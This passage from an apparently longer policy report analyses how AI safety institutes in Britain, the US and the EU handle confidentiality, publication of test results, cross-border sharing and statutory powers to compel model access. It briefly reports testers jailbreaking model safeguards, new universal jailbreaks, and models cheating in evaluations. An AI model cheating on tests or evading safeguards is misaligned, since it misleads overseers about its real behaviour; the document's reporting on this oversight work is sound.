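Sections 24, 35, 36 and 43 also require a British department to release information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 23 has no such test, so UK AISI can refuse to release anything that GCHQ supplied. American agencies can generally withhold information only if they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) cited this rule in asking for the White House's framework for reviewing models before release.

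In *Food Marketing Institute v Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, so a confidentiality clause is useful evidence of confidentiality. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the confidentiality protections in Trump's June 2026 order as critical for developers worried about public disclosure requests. But a president can't add an exemption to the Freedom of Information Act, so the order helps a company only if its information fits an exemption Congress has already provided.

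Section 41 and Exemption 4 both protect information that came from someone else, so they cover a developer's description of its safeguards much better than a score the institute produced itself. To withhold its own results, UK AISI would more likely cite commercial harm, national security or section 22A, which protects unfinished research that the researchers intend to publish.

The same problem affects a signed access agreement. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a tribunal held that a contract between a council and an airline was not information the council had obtained from the airline. A British department should therefore expect to justify withholding an access agreement under section 43 and weigh the public interest. This would be easier if it put the general terms in a document fit for publication and the technical details in a confidential annex.

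### Requests so far

No request for an institute's access agreements or unpublished test results seems to have led to a public ruling in either country. The closest American case concerns the White House framework. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four federal bodies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had also filed a request, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

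The first replies were discouraging. El-Mallawany (2026) told the court under oath in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* that the Office of the National Cyber Director had answered on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days. The White House science office refused to accept a request sent as an attachment. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged theirs by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued. NIST was not among the defendants.

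In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of 30 documents, 60 pages in all:

- the seven-page framework, which the government withheld on grounds of national security, another statute and privilege;
- a draft executive order from May, which it called privileged;
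- 28 messages to AI developers about "trusted partners" cleared for early access, which it withheld partly because they drew on confidential customer lists.

The government seems to have its strongest case for withholding the customer lists, since companies usually keep such lists private and gave these to the government in confidence. Withholding the framework is harder to defend. El-Mallawany cited reports that the White House had admitted the framework was not classified, and TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a spokesperson defending the secrecy of unclassified material. Yet the government later relied on Exemption 1, which covers only classified documents, so a judge would want to know when the framework was classified. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but a senior official has to take part and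 consider each document separately.

The government also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts from disclosure warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government. That exemption doesn't obviously cover a document that officials wrote themselves. Hammond's argument that the agencies had no executive privilege to rely on goes too far, because the privilege for presidential communications can extend to the President's close advisers. The better objection is that officials had shown the final text to invited companies in August, so it was no longer purely internal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November.

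Requests about less sensitive matters have been more successful. In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, Feathers (2024) asked NIST for records of the consortium around the US institute and received some documents in an interim response. In Britain, someone asked how the institute had chosen guests for a conference in San Francisco and what the event would cost. DSIT released part of the information after seven days (*Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference*, 2024).

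British requesters who want commercial information have less reason for hope. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Information Commissioner let the department use sections 36 and 43 to withhold details of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. The decision did not concern model testing, but a department would probably make the same arguments against releasing an access agreement.

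MPs can also ask, but they get no more information. In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is a weak reason to refuse a yes-or-no answer about models already on sale, especially when the government had been willing to mention Google's cooperation.

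### Choosing what to publish

An institute doesn't have to wait for a request. It has four broad choices after a test.

| Choice | Who decides in practice | The developer's part | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | The institute, unless ministers or the White House intervene | Checks for errors and secrets; has a veto only if the agreement grants one | A claim over a false finding or a leaked secret |
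| Summary | The same people | The same checks, and perhaps a request to stay anonymous | Readers may still identify the company, or missing detail may mislead them |
| Private report to the developer | Usually the institute | Can dispute the result and fix the fault | Small, unless the report reaches outsiders |
| Silence | Anyone with authority over the institute | May welcome it, but can't require it without a contractual right | Few lawsuits, but more information requests |

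The British and American institutes chose to publish a fairly full report on their pre-deployment test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two such joint tests that NIST lists. They compared the model with earlier ones on biology, hacking and software development, and tested its safeguards. In most cases the US testers got past those safeguards with publicly known methods. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release in October 2024, so the company had a chance to act on them before they were published. Customers could read the findings only four weeks after the release, when the model was already in use.

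The institute has more freedom with open-weight models because it can test them without an access agreement. In July 2026 UK AISI and the US centre published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber abilities. Without an access agreement, Moonshot had no contractual right to see a draft, but the institutes would still have been wise to offer it a chance to correct factual errors. The US centre's official tasks include promoting American technology, and readers may reasonably wonder whether that affects its judgement of a Chinese rival.

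A summary that protects secrets can omit details that readers want. In May 2024 UK AISI published results for five models without naming them. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) describes immediate speculation about which versions it had tested. A customer could learn that popular models had weak safeguards, but not whether their own supplier's did. UK AISI has said that it can't release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

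There is good reason to report some faults privately. UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against biological misuse, including new universal jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Publishing the methods would have helped attackers before the companies could respond. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes working with developers to strengthen models using such findings. The same method may also work on a rival's model, so the access agreement should let the institute warn other developers about a shared weakness without revealing whose model it was found in.

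A pause in publication is easiest to justify when it is short. According to Gizmodo, officials meant the June 2026 pause in the US centre's reports to last while the government implemented Trump's executive order. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) tied that request to keeping America's competitive edge, so openness also has supporters outside the safety movement.

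The pause was not complete. NIST lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, and the Kimi K3 report also appeared after the instruction. But *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) reports that the centre had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the block on reports. If the centre still publishes on Chinese models but says little about American ones, the public will know least about the models most Americans use.

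Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but none to hide how the programme works. This suggests that an institute should publish its procedures and the list of models it has tested, and withhold only the questions or methods that would help an attacker. The Associated Press points out that the US government already crash-tests cars and shares the data. AI testing can't be quite so open, because some of its details could help people cause harm in a way that crash-test data doesn't.

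### When a published finding is wrong

An institute might report that a model readily explains how to make a nerve agent, and the company might lose a large customer before it can prove that the testers had misread harmless answers.

In Britain the company could sue the department for defamation. Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a business has to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The department could defend the statement as true, as an honest opinion or as a responsible publication on a matter of public interest. The public-interest defence would be stronger if the department could show that the testers had repeated the result and asked the company for its response. A clause giving the developer two weeks to comment therefore protects the institute as well.

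Ministers can get stronger legal protection for a very contentious report if either House of Parliament orders its publication. Under the Parliamentary Papers Act 1840, a court must then stop a claim over the report. Governments have used this procedure for public inquiry reports. It would be excessive for routine test results, and it would leave a wronged company without a remedy.

An American company would struggle to get damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes libel and misrepresentation (28 U.S.C. § 2680(h)), so the United States generally can't be sued for either. The company could ask a court to set the report aside, but in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v EPA* (2002) a federal appeals court refused to review an official report on the dangers of second-hand smoke, because the report had no direct legal consequences. A court would probably treat a voluntary test result the same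 way. The company could still ask NIST for a correction under the agency's information-quality procedure.

The difference matters for joint reports. If the US centre made an error and both institutes published it, the British department would be easier to sue. The partners should agree in advance who will check each result and how they will correct mistakes. They should also record which claims come from which institute, which would be easy in a report that combines separate tests.

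A finding can also be wrong in the company's favour. Someone harmed after relying on a reassuring report would find it hard to win damages in either country. English courts rarely hold the writer of a general report responsible to every reader, and the American exclusion covers misrepresentation. The institute should still correct the error prominently, because other governments may be relying on the result.

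### Sharing between governments

On 1 April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on testing advanced AI. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* summarises its aims as joint tests, shared research, shared access to models and staff exchanges. The governments planned to start with a publicly accessible model, which was sensible because it avoided most questions about a developer's secrets.

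Governments like non-binding texts for this kind of work because they can sign them quickly and revise them easily as tests change. In Britain, a treaty that needs ratification normally has to be laid before Parliament for 21 sitting days. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, although presidents make many binding agreements without that vote. An MoU requires neither step. But if the American government asks developers to withhold models from British testers, as it reportedly did in September 2026, Britain can only complain through diplomatic channels, because the promise to share access isn't binding.

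A non-binding text doesn't cancel existing duties. In 2023, DSIT's AI regulation team signed a much smaller MoU with the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that agreed to review some of the team's work. The published *Memorandum of Understanding* has the subject of the work blacked out. It is expressly not legally binding and must not be read as reducing either side's existing obligations, for instance under data protection law.

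The MoU nevertheless contains a detailed security procedure. Each side is to report a loss or leak within 24 hours, and a serious breach ends or suspends the arrangement at once. If a researcher sent official papers to a personal e-mail account, DSIT couldn't sue for breach of the MoU, but it could rely on the law of confidence. Data protection or official-secrets law might also apply, depending on the papers. An agreement between two governments works in much the same way, and each government is still bound by its own laws and its contracts with developers.

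Those contracts largely determine whether a developer must consent before its information crosses a border. If UK AISI has promised to keep a secret within the British government, it can't send that secret to Washington, even if ministers have signed an MoU about sharing. The US institute was open about sharing in its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing* reports that the institute planned to work with its British partner to give the companies feedback on their models, so both companies knew that a second government would be involved.

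The institute has more freedom to share its own conclusions than a developer's technical documents. It can usually tell an ally that a model has crossed a danger threshold without passing on those documents, unless the access agreement also treats results as confidential. The agreement should cover results and technical documents separately. It could allow immediate warnings about serious dangers, require consent for sharing technical details, and forbid the receiving government from passing anything on without permission.

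Section 19 of the UK's Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give information to the intelligence services for their work, despite any duty of confidence. UK AISI could therefore pass a developer's secret to GCHQ without the company's consent, and GCHQ could share it with a foreign partner if GCHQ's own functions and rules allowed. This is useful in an emergency, but if officials did it routinely, companies would have good reason to share less.

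Wider cooperation mostly concerns methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in 2024, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good testing practice and open questions in measurement. Members can discuss how to score a test without exchanging secrets, and these discussions make it easier to trust each other's results.

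### Testing without exchanging secrets

Some of these problems would be smaller if the tester never saw the model's weights and the developer never saw the questions. In March 2026 the US centre signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into evaluations in which the data, the model or the test must stay confidential.

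OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets a researcher analyse data they can't copy. In a simple version, the owner keeps the real data on its own server and gives the researcher imitation data to practise on. The researcher writes a program and submits it to the owner, who checks it, runs it on the real data and returns only the approved answer.

A safety test is harder because the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret and the testers want to keep their questions secret. They might put the encrypted model and questions into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't normally look into. The enclave would decrypt them, run the test and release only a score. British testers could then examine a model on an American server without receiving its weights or revealing their questions.

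The method depends on both sides agreeing which program to run and what it outputs, and on the enclave having no flaws. A score can also hide cheating. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in its evaluations, which testers may only discover by reading a step-by-step record of what a model did. Those records can reveal both the test questions and the developer's secrets, so the parties would still have to decide who may read them.

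The software also cannot make a developer supply its newest model or a government publish an unwelcome result. NIST's announcement sets out research aims without promising a finished system, and it gives measuring AI's effect on workers' productivity as an example of a possible use. That is a reasonable place to start, since a leak from a productivity study would do far less harm than a leak of weapons questions.

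## Deciding whether to give the institute powers in statute

No contract or software can make an unwilling developer hand over a model, so a government that wants guaranteed access needs legislation. Ministers often call this putting the institute on a statutory footing. They may mean that the law will secure the institute's existence, let someone demand models or information, or let someone delay or stop a release. It matters which of these a minister is promising, because a law that only secured the institute's existence would barely affect a developer, while an order to stop a release could disrupt its plans for a year.

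### What each kind of statute needs

A legislature can secure an institute's existence with a short law that names the body, lists its functions, protects its head from arbitrary dismissal and provides a budget. South Korea's Act does some of this. A law limited to these provisions places no obligations on companies, so it should pass more easily than one that does, but the institute's testers would still have to ask companies for access to their models.

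A power to demand access takes more drafting, and the statute must first define which companies have to comply. A threshold based on the computing power used in training tells a developer in advance whether the law applies, but it goes out of date as developers learn to build strong models with less. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would stay useful for longer, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold, and they may need the power to demand access in order to run the test. The statute could presume that the law applies above a certain amount of computing power, and let officials add other models after hearing from the developer.

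A power to stop a model's release needs the strongest safeguards, because a mistaken order could let a rival overtake the developer. The statute has to set how much evidence officials need and whether an order stays in force during an appeal. If an appeal suspended the order, the developer could publish the model's weights before the court heard the case, and nobody could recall them.

The table suggests what to put in each kind of statute.

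| | Secure existence | Power to demand access | Power to delay or stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The government | Developers above a threshold, including foreign ones that sell in the country | The same developers, and perhaps companies that host their models |
| Trigger | None | A planned release, risky internal use or a serious incident | Evidence of a defined danger that milder measures can't control |
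| Security duties | Ordinary government rules | Approved premises, access logs, limits on sharing and prompt notice of a leak | The same, with care over reasons that would help an attacker |
| Appeal | A route for the head to contest dismissal | A quick challenge to an excessive demand | A hearing first if time allows, then a court ruling within weeks |
| Penalties | None | Fines for refusals and false answers | Larger fines, and court orders against a company that carries on |
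| Funding | A budget for several years | Money for secure computers and more testers | Money for investigators and lawyers, perhaps from a levy on developers |

In most countries with an institute, most of the leading AI developers are foreign. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that the majority of the most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British statute could still apply to any company that offers its model to British customers. In practice, the strongest sanction would be exclusion from the British market, which matters much less to developers than the American or European market.

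### How the EU AI Office compels a developer

The EU AI Office is the best working example of compulsion. Under the AI Act, all companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt such a model, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

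Suppose a developer's documents claim that its new model gives no useful help with biological weapons, but barely describe the tests behind the claim.

The AI Office would normally begin with a request for information, perhaps after an informal "structured dialogue" with the company. According to *Article 91* in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The office can ask for the documents the Act requires and for anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

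The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office run its own evaluation of a model to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. In either case, it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work and request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or other technical means, including source code.

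If the tests show that the model gives detailed help with a dangerous virus, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the company, and if the company offers a suitable remedy, such as better safeguards, the Commission can make that commitment binding. This is sensible because the company probably knows better than the officials how to fix its own model.

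The Commission can fine the company under Article 101 if the company has intentionally or negligently broken its duties, failed to answer a request properly, refused access or ignored a required measure. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

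The maximum is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

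A small developer could in theory lose three-quarters of a year's revenue, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. For a very large one, 3 per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. A company racing a rival to market might accept such a fine, especially as it would come much later. The power to take a model off the European market is therefore the stronger threat to the largest developers.

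These powers don't give the AI Office everything a safety institute would want. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is doubtful as a general rule, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission, however, considers that a developer's duties cover a model's whole life cycle. Article 92 doesn't give the office a set number of days with each new model before launch, and it doesn't mention versions without safeguards. The office could argue that "further appropriate technical means" include them, but a legislature that wants such access should say so explicitly.

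### The EU's first months of enforcement

The AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that before then the office could engage with developers only informally. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that enforcement could worsen an already tense relationship between the Commission and the big American companies.

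The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month or so. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September. The dates may differ because the office sent the requests in batches.

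According to Mondaq, the Commission sent companies two sets of questions. One asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. Arab 48 instead links these 30-odd companies to safety and security measures, but Mondaq's account is probably more reliable because it explains why each group received its questions.

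The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer. Under EU competition law, a company need not answer a simple request, though it must not give a false answer. Article 91 contains no such option, so a developer that relied on the title could be fined.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the office, says the office took a very cooperative approach before August and now expects companies to have prepared. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Businesses that build on someone else's model have a right to complain about its developer, which may alert the office to problems its own staff would miss.

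In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. By early December there was no public sign of a compulsory evaluation, a restriction or a fine. Companies also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The EU has therefore shown that a regulator can quickly send compulsory questions to dozens of developers, but it has not yet tested whether a regulator can make a reluctant developer hand over a model.

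### Britain's promise to legislate

In May 2024, the Commons science committee said it was concerned by suggestions that UK AISI had been unable to test unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. Labour won the election that July on a manifesto promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech two weeks later, the government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation.

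Ministers also promised to make the institute statutory. In November 2024 officials said that legislation to underpin its powers would make it easier to work with more companies (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). In January 2025 the government agreed with the science committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models (Society for Computers and Law, 2025, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*).

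The consultation does not seem to have appeared. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the new Trump administration. Narayan's update to Parliament on 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models.

A week later, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee was mainly concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when AI harms them. It wanted Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, and objected that large developers could pass liability on to weaker companies that use their systems.

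The business committee also called for a bill and a regulator in November, but it wants the regulator to do a different job. The regulator would be able to require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a material change in a system would trigger a new assessment. This regulator would deal mostly with a few developers, while the one the human rights committee has in mind would also have to deal with employers, prisons and police forces. One body could do both jobs, but ministers would have to stop the more numerous everyday complaints from crowding out the rarer and more technical work on frontier models.

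Narayan (2026) moved closer to legislation in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October that set out plans to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. He said the government would look at how organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that only the victims of incidents, such as operators of essential services, might have to report them.

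Her last point shows the weakness of using a cyber-security bill for this purpose. The bill's main job is to protect services such as power and water, so it naturally regulates the companies that run them. A hospital can report that an AI agent broke into its network, but it can't explain why the developer's safeguards failed.

Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator at the time.

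At the end of November, Burnham put more emphasis on an international agreement. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit in Britain in November 2027, the Associated Press reported. He proposed that developers report incidents and that independent experts assess how developers manage risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. UK AISI is to draft technical standards for the talks. Burnham does not seem to have promised a British law to impose these duties sooner. The business committee had warned twelve days earlier that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

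### A campaign's draft bill

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which has no official status. The bill would ban systems that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. It would also ban work to substantially automate AI research.

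The draft gives the enforcement powers to the Home Secretary, who could

- send inspectors to a company's premises and make it provide access to any AI system for testing;
- order it to stop an activity that contributes to the development of superintelligence, if it has broken the law or is likely to;
- issue an emergency direction for up to six months, renewable, even if the company has broken no rule.

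A company that developed a banned system could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Individuals could go to prison for life.

The inspection clause would let inspectors forbid the company to keep the test questions, or to watch or record the tests except where it needs to provide technical help. Any access law could usefully include this power, because it would help to stop developers from training models on government tests.

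Other parts of the draft need a lot of work. It gives companies no right to appeal against a suspension notice or an emergency direction. A company could still ask a court for judicial review, but judges usually consider whether a decision was lawful and leave its merits to the minister. The draft also sets no limit on how long a suspension notice can last, although it does limit emergency directions.

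The draft could even put UK AISI's own staff in breach of a law meant to support their work. It treats an activity designed to improve a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks as work towards superintelligence. Testers sometimes give a model extra training to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. This part of the draft binds the Crown and has no exemption for official testing.

The draft does not mention UK AISI, but the Home Secretary could appoint the institute's staff to carry out tests or, by regulations, give enforcement functions to another public authority. In an earlier briefing, ControlAI proposed turning the institute into an independent regulator that would license frontier developers. The draft's arrangement is better in this respect, because it would let the institute supply expertise without deciding whom to punish.

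### Bills in Congress

In 2024, two congressional committees approved bills to give the American institute a basis in statute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in July, and the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in September. Both would have written a centre at NIST into law and kept its testing voluntary, but they lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Because the institute still had no basis in statute, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could rename it and rewrite its task list five months later without asking Congress.

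Newer proposals focus more on developers' duties. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would leave the checking to private organisations overseen by the Commerce Department.

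The incidents of summer 2026 made the proposals more ambitious. Senate leaders discussed requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) also describes a power to stop a release and a plan to override state AI laws.

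Reuters adds that the negotiators were still deciding what role federal courts would have in blocking a model. Officials would need strong evidence and a fast hearing if they had to persuade a judge before stopping a release. If they could issue the order themselves and leave the company to challenge it, the delay would hurt the company. Congress would probably do best to require a court order in normal cases and let officials issue emergency orders lasting a few days.

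PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A company that broke one duty for 30 days would pay at most $7.5 million. A large developer could easily accept that as the cost of launching early, unless officials found many separate violations.

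Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that would give NIST a larger role. NIST would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and developers would have to give qualified testers the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Independent auditors would check compliance before a release. But senators had left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI package. President Trump had also suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

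### Whether compulsion would make testing better

The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued since 2024 that voluntary testing gives the public too little assurance, because the companies control what the testers see and nobody can act on a bad result. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro supports the point about access. Google shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it, and no law required earlier access. The claim that nobody can act on a bad result is harder to test, because institutes publish so few bad results. But the business committee was right that nothing guarantees action when a public assessment of a model differs from the company's own.

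American campaigners make a similar case. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies welcomed the developers' voluntary commitments but pointed out that the companies decide how far these go (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for standards set by the government.

A British access law would not have solved all of UK AISI's problems. If the White House asked an American company to keep a model from British testers, the company would face a conflicting legal demand from Britain and might delay its launch there. The law would still strengthen Britain's position, because the company would have a commercial reason to ask the White House for permission to share the model.

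Opponents of compulsion worry that it would end the cooperation that makes good tests possible. Developers have given testers prototypes that lack safeguards, as well as private details of their defences, and a badly written statute might not require them to share either. A company facing fines would probably send lawyers to the meetings its engineers now attend, and supply only what the law required.

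Statutory powers could make developers more guarded with the institute, but other industries suggest that this risk is manageable. Banks routinely talk to their supervisors, even though the supervisors can demand documents and punish false answers. The EU's structured dialogue is an attempt to keep AI developers talking to their regulator in the same way. A legislature can also make these powers a last resort, so that a company with a good voluntary agreement never receives a formal demand. It is too early to tell whether developers have become more guarded with the AI Office since August.

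Compulsory powers could also slow research. When a test result can lead to a fine or a ban, the company has a strong reason to challenge the method in court. The testers then have to keep records that can serve as evidence and treat every company alike, and they may hesitate to fix a test that they find is flawed halfway through. Such caution is reasonable for a regulator, but it is a serious burden on scientists whose subject changes every few months.

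The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes avoiding this by making UK AISI an independent, technical body with no regulatory role. It would improve evaluations, promote international standards and support outside assessors. This would protect the researchers from ministers and from litigation, but it would not give them access to a model that a developer refused to share, so the government would still have to give someone the power to require access.

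Becoming a regulator would also give the institute a new reason to be cautious about publishing its findings. If it allowed a model onto the market in March and discovered a serious danger in June, publishing the discovery would mean admitting a mistake. An institute that only gave advice could publish more freely, because it would not have approved the model.

#### A separate regulator or private auditors

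The business committee's plan avoids this conflict by keeping UK AISI as an adviser to a separate regulator. The regulator could have the power to demand access and appoint the institute's staff to do the testing, much as the Commission can appoint outside experts under Article 92. But a new regulator would be expensive and slow to set up, since it needs a head, an office and lawyers before it can start work. It also needs enough scientists of its own to understand the institute's reports, and those scientists are scarce.

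Legislators can instead leave the checks to private auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would require developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and submit to audits by independent verification organisations (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026). It would also suspend state laws on AI models for three years. Private auditors can pay more than a government and hire faster. They could handle routine checks, such as whether a company had followed its own safety plan, and leave the institute free to study new dangers.

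If an AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, it may look for a lenient one, and auditors that delay too many launches will lose customers. Critics have long made the same complaint about financial auditing. Private auditors also can't see the secret intelligence behind some weapons tests, and giving each extra firm access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. A government that uses private auditors should therefore choose the auditor for each model, or at least approve the choice, and have its institute repeat some of the tests.

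Most countries would probably do best to give the institute a secure existence and a duty to advise, and to give a regulator the power to demand models and stop releases. Private auditors could do the routine checks. The legislature could begin by protecting the institute, because that requires no agreement on which models are dangerous, and add a power to demand access when a developer refuses a reasonable request.

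That power should be usable as soon as the act takes effect. If officials still have to write regulations before they can demand a model, testers may wait a long time, as they have under the Crime and Policing Act for permission to test image generators.
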